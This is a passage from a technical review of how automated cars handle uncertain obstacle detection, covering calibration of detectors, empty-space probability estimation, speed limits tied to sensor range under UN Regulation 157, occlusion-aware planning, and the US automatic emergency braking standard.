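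Cameras can also help lidar to reject false anomalies. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) let camera images change the network's internal description of each lidar point by at most 10%, to limit the harm from a bad image. The validation scans contained 193.9 million points, of which 87,499 were anomalous. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, the lidar method they started from wrongly flagged 67.5 million normal points, most of them on the road surface. Adding cameras cut this to 20.6 million. The combined system still did better than lidar alone when the camera images were missing or corrupted.

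Even so, only about 0.4% of the flagged points were anomalous. Li and colleagues' method flagged just 1.4% of normal points while catching the same share of anomalous ones. It is therefore about 66 times as likely to flag an anomalous point as a normal one, but about 97% of its flags would still be false because only one point in 2,200 is anomalous. Software can remove many of these false flags by grouping neighbouring points and comparing successive scans. The share of false flags would be higher in ordinary driving, because obstacles are rarer there than in STU, where someone placed one in almost every sequence.

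The scores also cover only points within 50 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop under hard braking, so a perfect score on STU wouldn't show that the car could avoid an armchair on a motorway.

### Why calibration leaves out misses

Because software can miss obstacles, it would help to have a reliable estimate of how likely a patch of road is to be empty when the software detects nothing there. The usual calibration test for detectors doesn't assess this, because it covers only the boxes they report. It sorts the boxes into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of boxes that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error.

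Suppose a detector reports 100 vehicles, each with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are real. Its calibration error is zero whether the road held 80 vehicles or 200, because the calculation leaves out any vehicle the detector missed.

Mahin and colleagues' results show how misleading this can be. At night, YOLO11m's calibration error over all classes fell from 0.021 to 0.014, meaning that its confidence in its boxes matched their accuracy better. But its recall for trucks fell from 0.59 to 0.23, so it missed most of them.

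*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) proposes a definition of calibration that does cover missed objects. It gives every location without a box a confidence of zero, so a missed truck counts as an event to which the detector assigned zero probability. This exposes the error in a test, but a planner still gets the same zero for every location without a box, however foggy it is there.

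### A detector that estimates empty space

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a camera detector that estimates the probability that any given region of the image is empty. For each pixel, a neural network outputs an intensity, *λ*, the expected number of object centres per unit of area. Multiplying each pixel's intensity by its area and summing over a region gives *Λ*, the expected number of centres in that region.

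The detector treats the centres as a Poisson process, a standard model for events scattered at random. The probability that a region holds exactly *n* centres is then

*P*(*n* centres) = *Λ*ⁿ exp(−*Λ*) / *n*!

For *n* = 0 this becomes exp(−*Λ*), the probability that the region holds no centre. The exponential comes from dividing the region into *k* small cells, each with a probability *Λ*/*k* of holding a centre. If the cells are independent, the chance that all are empty is (1 − *Λ*/*k*)ᵏ, which approaches exp(−*Λ*) as the cells shrink. With *Λ* = 0.001 the region is 99.9% likely to be clear, and with *Λ* = 0.1 about 90%.

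Summing also avoids the probability dilution described earlier. If ten places each have a 0.045% chance of containing a truck, their chances add up to *Λ* = 0.0045, so the probability of a truck somewhere on the path is still about 0.45%.

During training, the network tries to minimise

loss = *Λ*(whole image) − sum of ln *λ* at each real centre

The first term penalises intensity everywhere, and the second rewards it where there is an object. Suppose one kind of region contains a centre in one image in 1,000. Apart from a constant, its average loss is *Λ* − 0.001 ln *Λ*, which is lowest at *Λ* = 0.001. The network therefore minimises its average loss by predicting the true frequency, including for regions where it can't see an object but objects sometimes turn up.

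A region can hold no centre and still be blocked, because a truck centred beside it may extend into it. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore added a prediction of each object's width and height. For a rectangular region of width *a* and an object of width *w* whose centre is a horizontal distance *d* from the region's centre, the two overlap horizontally if

*w* ≥ 2*d* − *a*

The same condition applies to height, and the object blocks the region only if it meets both conditions. The detector multiplies the intensity at each possible centre by the probability that an object there would be large enough, then adds up the results.

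Suppose a region is 40 pixels wide and a possible truck is centred 60 pixels to one side of the region's centre. The truck reaches the region if it is at least 80 pixels wide. If the network predicts a width of 100 pixels with a typical error of 10, the truck has about a 93% chance of being wide enough, under the distribution that Riedlinger and colleagues use for such errors. If the intensity around the truck's centre adds up to 0.02 and the truck is certainly tall enough, it contributes 0.0186 to *Λ*, and the region is about 98.2% likely to be clear. Counting only centres inside the region would have ignored this truck.

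### How well the probabilities held up

Riedlinger and colleagues tested the detector on three datasets: Cityscapes (street scenes from German cities), VisDrone (aerial images of Chinese cities) and TiROD (images recorded by a small robot). They placed 50 random boxes in each test image, used the detector to estimate how likely each box was to be clear, and compared the estimates with the labels. The Cityscapes test used 25,000 boxes of each size.

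For comparison, they used segmentation networks, which give every pixel a probability of being road. Multiplying these over a box gives the probability that all of it is road only if the pixels are independent. They aren't, because one truck covers many pixels, so the product shrinks too fast as the box grows. If each pixel is 99.9% likely to be road, a box of 1,000 pixels comes out as 37% likely to be clear and one of 2,000 pixels as 14%.

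On Cityscapes boxes of 1,000 pixels, one such segmentation network had a calibration error of 0.2245. The same network design, trained to output an intensity, had an error of 0.0029, or about 0.3 percentage points. This comparison overstates the improvement because the two versions had different tasks. The segmentation network had to predict whether a box contained only road, with no buildings or sky, while the new detector only had to predict whether it contained the centre of a person or vehicle.

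A low calibration error is also easy to achieve on the new detector's task, because about 99% of the boxes were clear. Software that gave every box a 99% chance of being clear would have had almost no calibration error. Faster R-CNN's confidence scores, combined in the same way as the segmentation probabilities, gave an error of 0.9915, which implies that they made almost every box look blocked. Rescaling the scores for boxes of this one size cut the error to 0.0023, slightly lower than the new detector's.

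The rescaling stopped working when the box size changed. The new detector has an advantage here because its intensity can be summed over a region of any size, and a planner has to check regions of many sizes. On Cityscapes, its error stayed below 0.02 for every size tested, from 250 to 10,000 pixels.

Predicting whether any part of an object overlaps the box matters more for driving, but the results for this were weaker. The calibration error on Cityscapes was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the network and the size of the box, and on VisDrone it reached 0.23. An error of 0.05 is an average gap of five percentage points, which is 50 times the 0.1% braking threshold used earlier, though Riedlinger and colleagues call the errors small. The average doesn't show whether the error is that large for the nearly certain cases on which a braking decision depends.

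The detector was also somewhat worse at finding objects. Its average precision on Cityscapes was between 49% and 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN, and one version ran at about half the speed. Riedlinger and colleagues don't claim that it finds objects better than standard detectors, which have had years of refinement.

### Ten errors in 10,000 scenes

Software can get a perfect calibration score overall and still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 scenes a 99.9% chance of being clear, and ten of them contain an obstacle. That matches the predicted error rate of 0.1%. But if all ten are among 50 foggy scenes, then 20% of the foggy scenes contain an obstacle, which is 200 times the predicted rate.

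Engineers can fix this by checking calibration separately for each condition. In this example, they could correct the output to 80% clear in fog and almost 100% elsewhere. Overall calibration would be no better, but the car would now slow down in fog, where it should. Riedlinger and colleagues report one calibration error for each dataset and box size but don't separate the results by weather or darkness, so they can't rule out a pattern like this.

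Checking each condition takes a lot of data. If the software made no errors in 50 foggy scenes, its true error rate in fog could still be as high as 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 independent foggy scenes without an error. Fifty boxes from one image don't count as 50 independent tests, because they share the same fog. Dividing the data further, by time of day or distance, leaves fewer scenes in each group.

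The car must also recognise the condition while driving. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes changed conditions, such as unusual weather, from new kinds of object. For changed conditions, its methods almost always scored above 99% on a measure of how often they rated a changed scene as more unusual than a normal one. A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee timely recognition on the road, as the crashes in the Tesla investigation suggest. But fog affects the whole image, so software may detect the fog even when it misses the truck. It can't apply a separate correction for scenes with an armchair unless it has already detected the armchair.

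### Objects that nobody labelled

The point-process detector doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar objects. It learned from labelled people and vehicles in Cityscapes, so its 99.9% means that a region is probably clear of people and vehicles. An armchair in a training image has no label, and the loss penalises any intensity the network assigns there. The calibration test uses the same kinds of label, so a region that contained an armchair would count as correct if the detector marked it clear.

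Shoeb and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, so if fog completely hides a truck from a camera, more training images won't reveal it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network hasn't learned, so more training images of armchairs would reduce its uncertainty about them. Riedlinger and colleagues say that their detector covers aleatoric uncertainty and that other methods could add epistemic uncertainty.

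One such method is to train several networks and check where their predictions differ. When Riedlinger and colleagues did this with five networks, detection improved but calibration stayed about the same, and the predictions differed mainly around the centres of objects the networks had already found. Comparing several networks also worked poorly on STU, because each network often classified unfamiliar objects as familiar ones with high confidence, and networks trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake.

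An anomaly detector could add a second estimate for unlabelled objects. Suppose, with invented figures, that one stretch of road in 100,000 has such an object in the lane, and that the detector flags half of these stretches and 1% of the others. A flag then raises the probability that an unlabelled object is in the lane from 0.001% to about 0.05%, which is half the braking threshold. If such objects were ten times as common, the same flag would raise the probability to 0.5% and the car should brake. The decision therefore depends on how often unlabelled objects appear on the road, which is hard to count for the same reason they are hard to detect.

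## Slowing down for what the sensors cannot rule out

A detector that misses trucks in fog, or whose training data had no label for an armchair, won't improve during a journey, but the car can drive more slowly so that it needs less clear road to stop. Several proposals therefore leave the detector unchanged and make the car slow down for obstacles its sensors can't rule out.

### Stopping within the distance known to be clear

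Road law has long had a similar rule for human drivers. Michigan, Ohio and some other American states forbid drivers to go too fast to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead". According to an appeals opinion from the Michigan Courts (2025), breaking this rule is negligence per se, meaning that the breach alone establishes negligence. The rule doesn't apply if a sudden emergency that the driver did not create caused the collision. Bad weather doesn't necessarily count as such an emergency. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1998) rejected the argument that a sudden white-out in snow excused a driver for hitting a truck.

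For an automated car, the same rule gives a speed limit that depends on the sensors. Let *v* be the car's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *a* its braking and *R* the distance within which it reliably detects obstacles. The car can stop in time if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *R*

The highest speed that satisfies this is

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*

Suppose the reliable range is 60 metres, the delay is half a second and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a little less than the hard braking in earlier examples. The highest safe speed is then 24 metres per second (86 km/h), because the car covers 12 metres during the delay and 48 while braking. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed falls to about 63 km/h.

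| Reliable range | Highest speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 120 m | 126 km/h | 91 km/h |

Halving the range reduces the safe speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The calculation assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If the worst case is a truck moving steadily at 5 metres per second, the car only has to slow to the truck's speed, and the limit rises to 29 metres per second (104 km/h). But if the truck turns out to be parked, a car travelling at that limit will hit it at about 62 km/h.

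The hardest number to establish is the reliable range, meaning the distance at which the sensors almost always detect the obstacle in question, rather than the greatest distance at which they have ever detected something. It differs between a lit truck, a dark car and an armchair. In the Philadelphia crash, the stopped Elantra first appeared in the Ford's log at a distance of 15 metres. If that were the system's reliable range for a dark, stationary car at night, the rule would limit the Ford to about 39 km/h. One crash can't establish a typical range, but this example shows why a carmaker might resist the rule, which would prevent a system with poor detection at night from travelling at motorway speed.

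The rule also requires the same speed however rare obstacles are, whether one stretch of road in 100 has a stopped truck or one in a million. Engineers can therefore use it for hazards whose frequency nobody has measured. But the car may lose time on every foggy journey to avoid a crash that would almost never have happened. A threshold based on the harm of each error would account for that lost time.

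### How UN Regulation 157 ties speed to range

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already applies a version of this rule to some automated cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. These systems have primary control of the car, so the regulation doesn't apply to partial automation such as BlueCruise. *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that the original version allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic jam assistant. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

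The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect, and that distance limits the top speed the manufacturer may claim for it. The table shows some of the required ranges, along with the car's stopping distance if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, as the regulation assumes.

| Top speed | Required detection range | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m |
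| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m |

At 80 km/h and above, the difference between the two distances allows a delay of about half a second. For a range of 60 metres, the stopping formula gives a speed of almost exactly 80 km/h, the same as the regulation's figure.

These ranges apply in good conditions. When fog shortens the actual range or a wet road weakens braking, the system must lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. Ford's rule that a car travelling above 65 mph ignores vehicles that have never moved would fail this requirement. If visibility is too low, the system can also stay off or return control to the driver.

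Testers check the declared range on a track, and the system must also run its own checks. After the car starts, for instance, it must confirm that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance. This can reveal a misaligned or failing sensor, but detecting a distant truck with bright lamps doesn't show that the system would detect a dark one. The regulation defines range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" but gives no detection probability. Much therefore depends on which targets the testers use and how well the manufacturer's software estimates the system's range in fog.

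The rules for changing lanes go further and require a system that detects nothing approaching from behind to assume that a vehicle is just beyond its rear detection range. The system must assume that this vehicle is travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. The car may change lanes only if the assumed vehicle wouldn't have to brake too hard.

The regulation is still changing. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

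### Planning for space the sensors cannot see

Researchers have extended the idea of an imaginary vehicle to any area that the sensors can't see. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) cite three Waymo collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV had hidden the other road user. Their software calculates everywhere a hidden vehicle could be, given limits on its speed and acceleration. As the car's view improves, the software rules out the places that the sensors show are empty.

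The planner then builds a tree of possible speeds for the next five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the car would avoid a collision when traffic behaves as predicted and nothing hidden emerges. At the end of each step, the car must also still be able to brake without hitting anything that could be hidden. The planner chooses the remaining branch that gives the smoothest ride close to the desired speed. If no branch passes, the car carries out the emergency stop that it checked in the previous planning cycle.

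Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second. Its view extended 50 metres ahead at first but only 15 near the crest. The car could stop within 15 metres only from about 11 metres per second or less, according to the stopping formula with their 0.2-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared. They compared three planners, with and without a stationary car hidden beyond the crest.

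- The planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and couldn't stop in time.
- The same planner with a safety filter braked hard after two seconds whether or not a car was there. When the road was empty, it then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.
- The new planner slowed early, so the filter never had to intervene, and it could still stop for the hidden car.

The second and third planners were both safe, but the third avoided the sudden braking that can cause a rear-end crash. It could do so because it had the location of the crest. A map can provide the location of a hill's crest, but not of a bank of fog.

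Nyberg and colleagues also assumed that the car detects everything in its line of sight, so their method wouldn't help with a truck in plain view that the detector misses. They suggest counting a smaller area as visible, so that the planner treats the outer edge of the car's view as possibly occupied. In fog, a planner using the same approach would treat everything beyond the sensors' reliable range as unseen.

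Other recent planners use less strict versions of this idea. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a scene in which one vehicle completely hides another. SparseDrive, an existing planner, stopped tracking the hidden vehicle and chose a route that would have crossed that vehicle's later path. The paper's own software kept tracking it and left more room. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes an earlier method that estimates the danger from hidden vehicles and converts it into a speed limit that changes as the car moves.

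### Accepting a small chance of collision

A car that prepares for every possible hidden road user can be very slow. The alternative is to set a maximum collision probability and let the car drive as fast as that limit allows.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, tested this with simulated pedestrians who stepped out from behind a parked truck at random intervals of about six seconds. They first ran many simulated approaches to estimate the chance of passing safely from each position and speed. During the test, their controller adjusted the car's speed whenever that chance fell below a target.

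With a target of 90% and a start 180 metres back, the car passed safely in 98% of runs and took 27 seconds on average. A controller that braked whenever there was any risk was safe in every run but took 55 seconds. From 120 metres, with a target of 95%, both were safe in 98% of runs, but the first took 23.5 seconds and the second took 31. A car that held a set speed was safe in 74% of runs.

The time saving is large, but each safety figure comes from only 50 runs, so the difference between 98% and 100% is a single run. One collision in 50 passes would be intolerable on a real street. A limit on collision risk strict enough for public roads would require slower driving, which might reduce the time saved. Pedestrians also appeared as often in the test as in the simulations used to design the controller, but engineers would have to estimate that rate for a real street.

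### How greater uncertainty can lower the computed risk

Probability dilution, described earlier for a planner that checks one place at a time, can also affect a planner that limits the total collision probability. In the invented truck example, the software put the chance of a stopped truck at 0.45%, and the car should brake above 0.1%. Suppose the radar's best estimate places the truck in the middle of the lane, with some sideways error. If the car is 1.9 metres wide and the truck 2.5, they collide when their centres are within 2.2 metres of each other sideways.

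| Typical sideways error | Chance that a truck, if real, is in the way | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Almost 100% | 0.45% |
| 5 m | 34% | 0.15% |
| 10 m | 17% | 0.08% |

With an error of 10 metres, the computed risk is below the threshold and the car drives on, even though the truck hasn't moved and only the measurement has become worse.

Satellite operators face a more extreme form of the problem. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, studied the calculation they use to decide whether to move a satellite out of the way. Let *r* be the combined radius of two objects and *s* the uncertainty in their separation, equal in both directions. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed collision probability is only

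1 − exp(−*r*²/(2*s*²))

If *s* equals *r*, this is 39%. If *s* is ten times *r*, it is 0.5%. The operator will then calculate at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, whatever the measurements show.

Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, and no single threshold works for every quality of data. One NASA group treats a computed probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold identifies 91% of impending head-on collisions when *s* is ten times *r*, 65% when it is 20 times *r*, and none when it is more than about 34 times *r*.

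Balch and colleagues conclude that such probabilities are unsafe as a measure of risk. But if the uncertainty and the base rate are correct, most objects with a poorly measured position will miss, and the low probability is accurate over many cases. In the truck example, most echoes with a 10-metre sideways error would come from objects outside the car's path, so braking for all of them could be a mistake. If an engineer exaggerates the uncertainty as a precaution, however, the computed risk falls below the true one.

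Serfling and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. When they exaggerated the uncertainty in the pedestrians' movements but understated the uncertainty in the robot's own position, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs in the densest crowd. When they exaggerated both, success fell to 67%, and the robot drove at 0.80 metres per second instead of 0.72 because its average predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%. Even in the successful runs, it was within collision distance of a pedestrian 4.8% of the time.

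To avoid the problem, Balch and colleagues recommend a different test for satellites. The operator draws a region around each object, large enough to contain its true position with a chosen reliability, and moves the satellite if the regions overlap. Worse data make the regions larger, so the operator moves the satellite more often.

### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the size of such a region without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers want a safety margin for errors in measured distance. They collect *n* past cases in which they know the true distance, and record how much further away the software placed each obstacle than it really was. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and use the one with rank

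*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

Here *α* is the accepted chance that the next error will exceed the margin. With 99 past errors and *α* = 0.1, *k* is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error.

This works because a new error from the same conditions, ranked together with the *n* past errors, is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places. The chance that it is no larger than the *k*th smallest past error is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), here 90%. The new case must be like the old ones, but the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

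For a guarantee of 1 in 1,000, *α* is 0.001. With 998 past errors, the formula gives a rank of 999, but there is no 999th error, so the margin has to be infinite. With 999, the margin is the largest error in the set. Engineers therefore need at least 999 relevant examples, and for a stopped truck in fog that means 999 stopped trucks in similar fog. Mahin and colleagues' night-time images contained only 22 trucks. With 22 examples, the strictest guarantee with a finite margin is 1 in 23.

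Missed obstacles make this harder. If the software never detects a truck, it has no estimated distance to compare with the true one, so the error is effectively infinite. A single missed truck among the 999 would make the margin infinite too. More examples would help only if the detector missed fewer than about one truck in 1,000, and the detectors tested so far miss far more.

Engineers could get enough examples by pooling fog with clear weather, but then, as with overall calibration, the guarantee might not hold in fog.

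### Keep-out zones in a foggy tunnel

Kim and Kim (2026) tried to solve this problem in *KEPT* for robots and drones in tunnels, where smoke or fog can make walls appear further away than they are. Their software surrounds the mapped walls with a keep-out zone, using a conformal margin with *α* = 0.1. The margin depends on how badly the lidar is affected in each direction. To measure this, the software compares the share of laser pulses that return with the share expected from the map, then sorts the result into one of four classes, each with its own margin.

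In recordings from a ground robot in smoke, a single margin for all conditions covered 87% of the unsafe places in the foggiest quarter of the data and 91% in the clearest quarter. Using a separate margin for each class of conditions brought coverage close to the 90% target in every class. A fixed buffer of 0.3 metres covered only 57% of the unsafe places overall.

Kim and Kim then flew a simulated drone through a tunnel. Their planner applied the same principle as assured clear distance, checking that both the planned path and each command let the drone brake before the zone. They compared it with a common approach that treats the zone as an obstacle and adds its own buffer and emergency stop. The table covers 189 matched cases in clear air and fog.

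| Method | Flights that entered the zone | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim's planner, up to 1.5 m/s | 8 | 132 |
| Common approach, up to 1.5 m/s | 27 | 126 |
| Common approach, up to 1.1 m/s | 17 | 135 |

The new planner entered the zone much less often. The difference in goals reached could easily be due to chance. As the last row shows, lowering the drone's top speed alone prevented ten of the 27 entries without reducing the number of goals reached.

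The drone could enter the zone without hitting a wall, since the zone extended well beyond the truly unsafe area. The experiment replayed zones from earlier flights, so it didn't test whether the drone could map the tunnel and choose its margins as it flew. It used only one route and one density of fog. The accepted error of 10% for each place on the map is also far higher than the 1 in 1,000 that a car might need.

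### Freezing, rear-end crashes and faster traffic

A vehicle that avoids every obstacle it can't rule out may stop moving altogether. Of the 201 flights that ran out of time in Kim and Kim's experiment, 189 had come to a standstill. In 15 flights in clear air, their planner never found an acceptable way to leave the starting point. Serfling and colleagues' robot had a milder form of the problem. Exaggerating only the pedestrians' uncertainty, rather than both kinds of uncertainty, raised its success rate in a moderately dense crowd from 91% to 99% but lengthened the journey from 45 seconds to 63.

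The stopping-distance rule is less likely to leave a car stuck, because a slow car needs little clear road. At 2 metres per second, with the half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, it can stop in about 1.3 metres. Moving slowly forward can also give the sensors a better view. A designer could also accept a weaker guarantee at walking pace, because hitting a parked truck at that speed would do little harm.

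Sudden braking can cause rear-end crashes, as the Zoox recall showed, but slowing down gradually carries less of that risk. Reducing speed from 30 to 24 metres per second over ten seconds requires a deceleration of only 0.6 metres per second squared, a tenth of that in the stopping calculation. Regulation 157 requires the car to restore a safe following distance without harsh braking, except in an emergency. Manufacturers must try to prevent significant string instability, in which each vehicle amplifies the speed changes of the one ahead.

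To slow gradually, however, a car needs warning. A car that enters a fog bank at 30 metres per second may find that its sensors' range has dropped to 60 metres. Even if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it will be above the safe speed for two seconds. Braking harder would shorten that time but increase the risk of being hit from behind, so software that recognises the fog early reduces both risks.

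Traffic that doesn't slow down is a harder problem. Suppose other drivers continue at 30 metres per second, take 1.5 seconds to react and brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car ahead is doing 24 metres per second, they need to notice it from only 12 metres away to avoid hitting it. If thick fog limits the automated car to 10 metres per second, they need 63 metres, and they probably can't see that far. The automated car could then stop for a parked truck but might be hit from behind.

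Matching the speed of traffic would reduce that danger, but the car couldn't stop in time for an obstacle in its lane. Handing control to a human wouldn't improve visibility in the fog. In such conditions the car would do better to leave the motorway early or not enter it. The law can also require a balance. Michigan's statute forbids both driving more slowly than is reasonable and proper and driving too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead.

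In lighter fog the cost is small. Driving ten kilometres at 24 metres per second instead of 30 takes 83 seconds longer.

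## Braking tests and the United States standard for automatic emergency braking

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to slow down when its sensors can't detect obstacles far enough ahead. For ordinary cars, the United States has written a standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which has to work at whatever speed the driver chooses. Crash records and track tests show how well AEB performs without such a standard and how much its performance depends on what is in front of the car.

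### Crashes with cars, trucks and motorcycles

Cicchino and Kidd (2024), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied more than 160,000 crashes in which a passenger vehicle ran into the back of another vehicle. In *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, they compared crash rates for vehicles with and without AEB and collision warning. According to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), the vehicles were from model years 2016 to 2020, and the crashes came from police reports in 18 states between 2017 and 2021.

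| Vehicle struck | Reduction in crash rate | Crashes left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 53% | 47 |
| Medium or heavy truck | 38% | 62 |
| Motorcycle | 41% | 59 |

The difference between cars and trucks is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Cicchino and Kidd controlled for the state and year of each crash and for the make, model year, class and engine type of the striking vehicle, but not for speed. If cars tend to hit trucks on faster roads, where AEB has less time to brake, speed rather than a failure to recognise trucks may explain part of the difference.

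Trucks and motorcycles barely affect the overall result, because 97% of the vehicles struck in rear-end crashes are passenger vehicles. Even if AEB had prevented no crashes into trucks or motorcycles, it would still have cut rear-end crashes by about 51%. But a truck or motorcycle is the vehicle struck in about 43% of fatal rear-end crashes. By these figures, hitting one is more than 20 times as likely to kill someone as hitting a car. Cicchino and Kidd estimate that AEB could prevent another 5,500 truck crashes and 500 motorcycle crashes a year if it worked as well for them as for cars.

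The study counts only crashes in which the equipped car hit something. When a car brakes needlessly and another vehicle runs into it, that is recorded as a crash by the vehicle behind. The 53% therefore measures the benefit of AEB without subtracting the harm from false alarms.

### Track tests with larger and smaller targets

On a test track, testers can approach every target at the same speeds, so differences in speed don't affect the comparison. Kidd and researchers from Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, drove five 2021 and 2022 models from Acura, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo toward 19 different vehicles and dummies. They tested at 31, 37 and 44 mph.

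The cars warned of a collision with the standard car dummy in about nine out of ten trials. They warned in fewer than eight out of ten for a school bus, a fire truck, a tractor-trailer and a box trailer, and in about seven out of ten for two motorcycle dummies. They therefore failed to warn at least twice as often for the large vehicles as for the car dummy, even though nothing hid the target. Their braking may have been worse than their warnings if they needed stronger evidence to brake than to warn, as Ford's cars did.

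Kidd suggested that the dimensions of very large vehicles confuse the software. Alternatively, the software's training data may have contained fewer of them. The warning rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

All five models had the highest rating, "superior", in IIHS's older test, which used a car dummy at 12 and 25 mph. By then almost every model tested had that rating. IIHS found that only 3% of police-reported rear-end crashes happen on roads with such low speed limits, and that a test at 35 to 45 mph would be relevant to more than ten times as many. In December 2023 the institute said it was replacing the old test with a faster one that uses a new car dummy and two motorcycle dummies. The new test also checks whether the car warns its driver about a real tractor-trailer. It probably measures only the warning because a car that failed to brake would hit the trailer.

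NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports preliminary results in which 2025 models still had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

### What standard 127 requires

Congress ordered a standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It covers cars, pickups and other vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) when loaded. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Most vehicles built from 1 September 2029 must comply, and small manufacturers have an extra year.

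The table summarises the tests in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In each test, the car must not touch the dummy.

| Dummy ahead | Test car's speed | Does the driver brake? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h | No | Daylight |
| Stopped car | 70–100 km/h | Yes | Daylight |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | No | Daylight |
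| Car moving at 20 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Yes | Daylight |
| Car that starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | Both versions | Daylight |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No | Daylight, with some runs in darkness |
| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No | Daylight and darkness |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No | Daylight and darkness |

The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), but above 80 km/h (50 mph) the tests include braking by the driver. In every run above that speed, the brake pedal is pressed one second after the warning, firmly enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 3.9 m/s²). Summaries often give the 100 km/h figure without mentioning the driver's braking.

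That braking alone would take about 98 metres to stop a car from 100 km/h, and the car travels up to 28 metres more in the second after the warning. AEB has to supply any extra braking needed. If the warning comes 76 metres from the stopped car, for example, about 48 metres remain when the driver brakes, so the moving car has to brake roughly twice as hard as it would from the driver's braking alone. In both Ford crashes, the driver did not brake.

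The standard also requires AEB to work at any speed between 6.2 and 90.1 mph and to brake when a collision with the vehicle ahead is imminent. A manufacturer couldn't, for example, switch it off above 53 mph. But above 62 mph the standard has no tests and sets no minimum reduction in speed, so a system that brakes late and slows the vehicle only slightly might still comply.

The tests in darkness use only pedestrians as obstacles. Testers run them at no more than 0.2 lux, far darker than a lit street, once with dipped headlights and once with full beam. The NTSB concluded that the standard addresses the situation in both Ford crashes, where the car came upon a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night. The standard's general requirement to brake appears to apply in the dark, but the avoidance tests would not have covered either crash, because testers approach a stopped car only in daylight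 and at no more than 62 mph.

Ford's cruise control could also keep ignoring vehicles it has never detected moving at high speeds, because the standard covers AEB but not cruise control. The standard would have affected Ford's design in one way, by barring manufacturers from letting ordinary drivers switch AEB off, which the Mach-E allowed, except in special cases such as towing.

### Braking too late to stop

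Braking can prevent most of the harm even when it doesn't prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph starts to brake 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle, it hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. The estimated risk of serious or fatal injury falls from 76% to under 1%.

The two speeds imply braking at about 0.9 g. A car braking that hard from 62 mph would stop in about 142 feet, almost the same distance. A system that recognised a stopped car just early enough to stop from 62 mph on its own could therefore remove nearly all the risk of serious injury at 74 mph, if it recognised the car at the same distance. This is a good reason to require AEB to operate at speeds where it can't be expected to avoid the collision.

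The braking threshold in the worked calculation of a stopped truck in fog also depends on how much harm braking prevents. When braking prevented only half the harm of a miss, the probability needed to justify it doubled. If braking prevents almost all the serious injuries, the threshold is nearly unchanged, even though the car still hits something.

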